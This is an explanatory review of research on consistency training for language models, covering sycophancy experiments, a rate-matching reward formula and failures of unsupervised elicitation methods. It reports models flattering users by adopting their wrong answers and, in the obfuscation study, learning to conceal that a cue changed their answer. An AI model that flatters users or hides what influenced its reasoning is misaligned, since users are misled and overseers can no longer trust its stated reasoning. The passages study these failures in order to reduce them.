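Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency much more widely. Standard training scores each answer separately, which they think hides many failures. For example, a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer the model gives when the user expresses no opinion.

They describe such comparisons with one general rule. Let *R* be a relation between two prompts and *S* the relation that should then hold between the answers. The consistency score is

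$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)] - 1$$

which is 0 if the answers satisfy the rule and −1 if they break it. For sycophancy, *R* holds if two prompts ask the same thing but express different user opinions, and *S* holds if the answers have the same meaning. For factual knowledge, *R* and *S* can require that contradictory statements get opposite verdicts.

Consistency training is appealing because noticing that two answers conflict is often easier than producing the right one, and it may not require an answer key. If the model gets a question right in one setting and wrong in another, training could lead it to give the right answer in both.

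Pres and colleagues include confident errors among the failures that consistency could address. They treat a model's stated confidence as a description of itself, which should match how often its samples are correct. But they acknowledge that this comparison needs an outside source of truth. Without one, a model can state a self-consistent error with high confidence and not break any consistency rule.

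They also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency rule in useless ways, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore recommend combining consistency with ordinary training rewards, or limiting how far the model may drift. They cite Africa and Mani's results on sycophancy, and argue that training should target particular inconsistencies, but they do not claim that models should be perfectly consistent.

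### Which comparisons can expose an error

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may both be wrong. Comparing them can therefore expose an error only if the second prompt keeps the model from repeating it.

| What changes between prompts | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated samples) | Guesses and random slips | Anything the model repeats |
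| The wording | Errors caused by a phrase or format | False beliefs and habitual mistakes in reasoning |
| A misleading cue | Answers that follow the cue | Errors the model also makes without the cue |
| The question, with a logical link | Answers that conflict with the model's other answers | False answers that fit together |

Comparing repeated samples is the weakest test. In the sycophancy experiment, every sample would respond to the same prompt, including the user's wrong answer, so a model could agree with that answer every time. Rephrasing the prompt, as Co-rewarding does, doesn't help if each version still contains the user's answer.

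Removing the user's answer does help if the model can then work out the correct one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied BCT and ACT to Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods made the models less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested. With ACT, for example, the smallest Gemma model resisted the suggestion on 64% of questions, up from 49%. BCT did this without lowering accuracy on the unmodified questions. Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the plain prompt, and Irpan and colleagues warn that the training could otherwise make it consistently unsafe.

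Africa and Mani think this explains why the same two methods increased sycophancy in their experiments, since their models were already sycophantic. That doesn't quite fit their example, in which the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no answer from the user for the model to agree with. Another possible reason for the increase is the damage suggested by the MMLU scores.

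Even when the plain answer is good, a model can learn to hide the cue's influence instead of resisting it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that models were less likely after BCT to mention a cue that had changed their answer. A control trained on two copies of the plain prompt showed that ordinary fine-tuning drift wasn't the cause. This happens because BCT trains the model to copy a whole response written without the cue, so any mention of the cue counts as a mistake.

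Their alternative compares only how often a behaviour occurs. If a model picks the suggested option with probability *p* when the cue is present and *p*₀ when it isn't, the reward for a sample is

$$r = -(p - p_0)(T - p)$$

where *T* is 1 if the sample picks that option and 0 if not. With rates of 40% and 5%, following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. When the rates match, every reward is zero. On types of cue that weren't in the training data, this reduced cue-following at least as well as BCT, and the models still mentioned the cues about as often as before, or more often. But if a model picks the same wrong option 60% of the time with or without the cue, the reward does nothing about it.

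Logically related questions can expose some errors that survive all of these tests. Suppose a model always dates both the Peace of Westphalia and the Treaty of the Pyrenees to 1648, but says that 11 years separated them. The three answers can't all be right, even though the model might give each one in every sample. But the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong, so training could restore consistency by changing the date of the Treaty of the Pyrenees to 1659 or by changing the 11 to 0. A related question is more decisive in the greatest common divisor example, because calculating whether 8 divides 18 rules out the user's answer.

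Labels can also be logically consistent without tracking truth. One family of methods looks for labels that are opposite for each claim and its negation. True and false satisfy this condition, but so do "this person agrees" and "this person disagrees". Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by planting misleading features in pairs of right and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the misleading feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

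On political statements, nearly every method sorted claims more by political leaning than by accuracy, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Methods like these also can't recover a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method that looks for consistent labels did no better than guessing when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun.

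Canavan and colleagues also mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A well-calibrated method would give the opinions scores near the middle, but their scores varied almost as widely as those for arithmetic, so the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the arithmetic.
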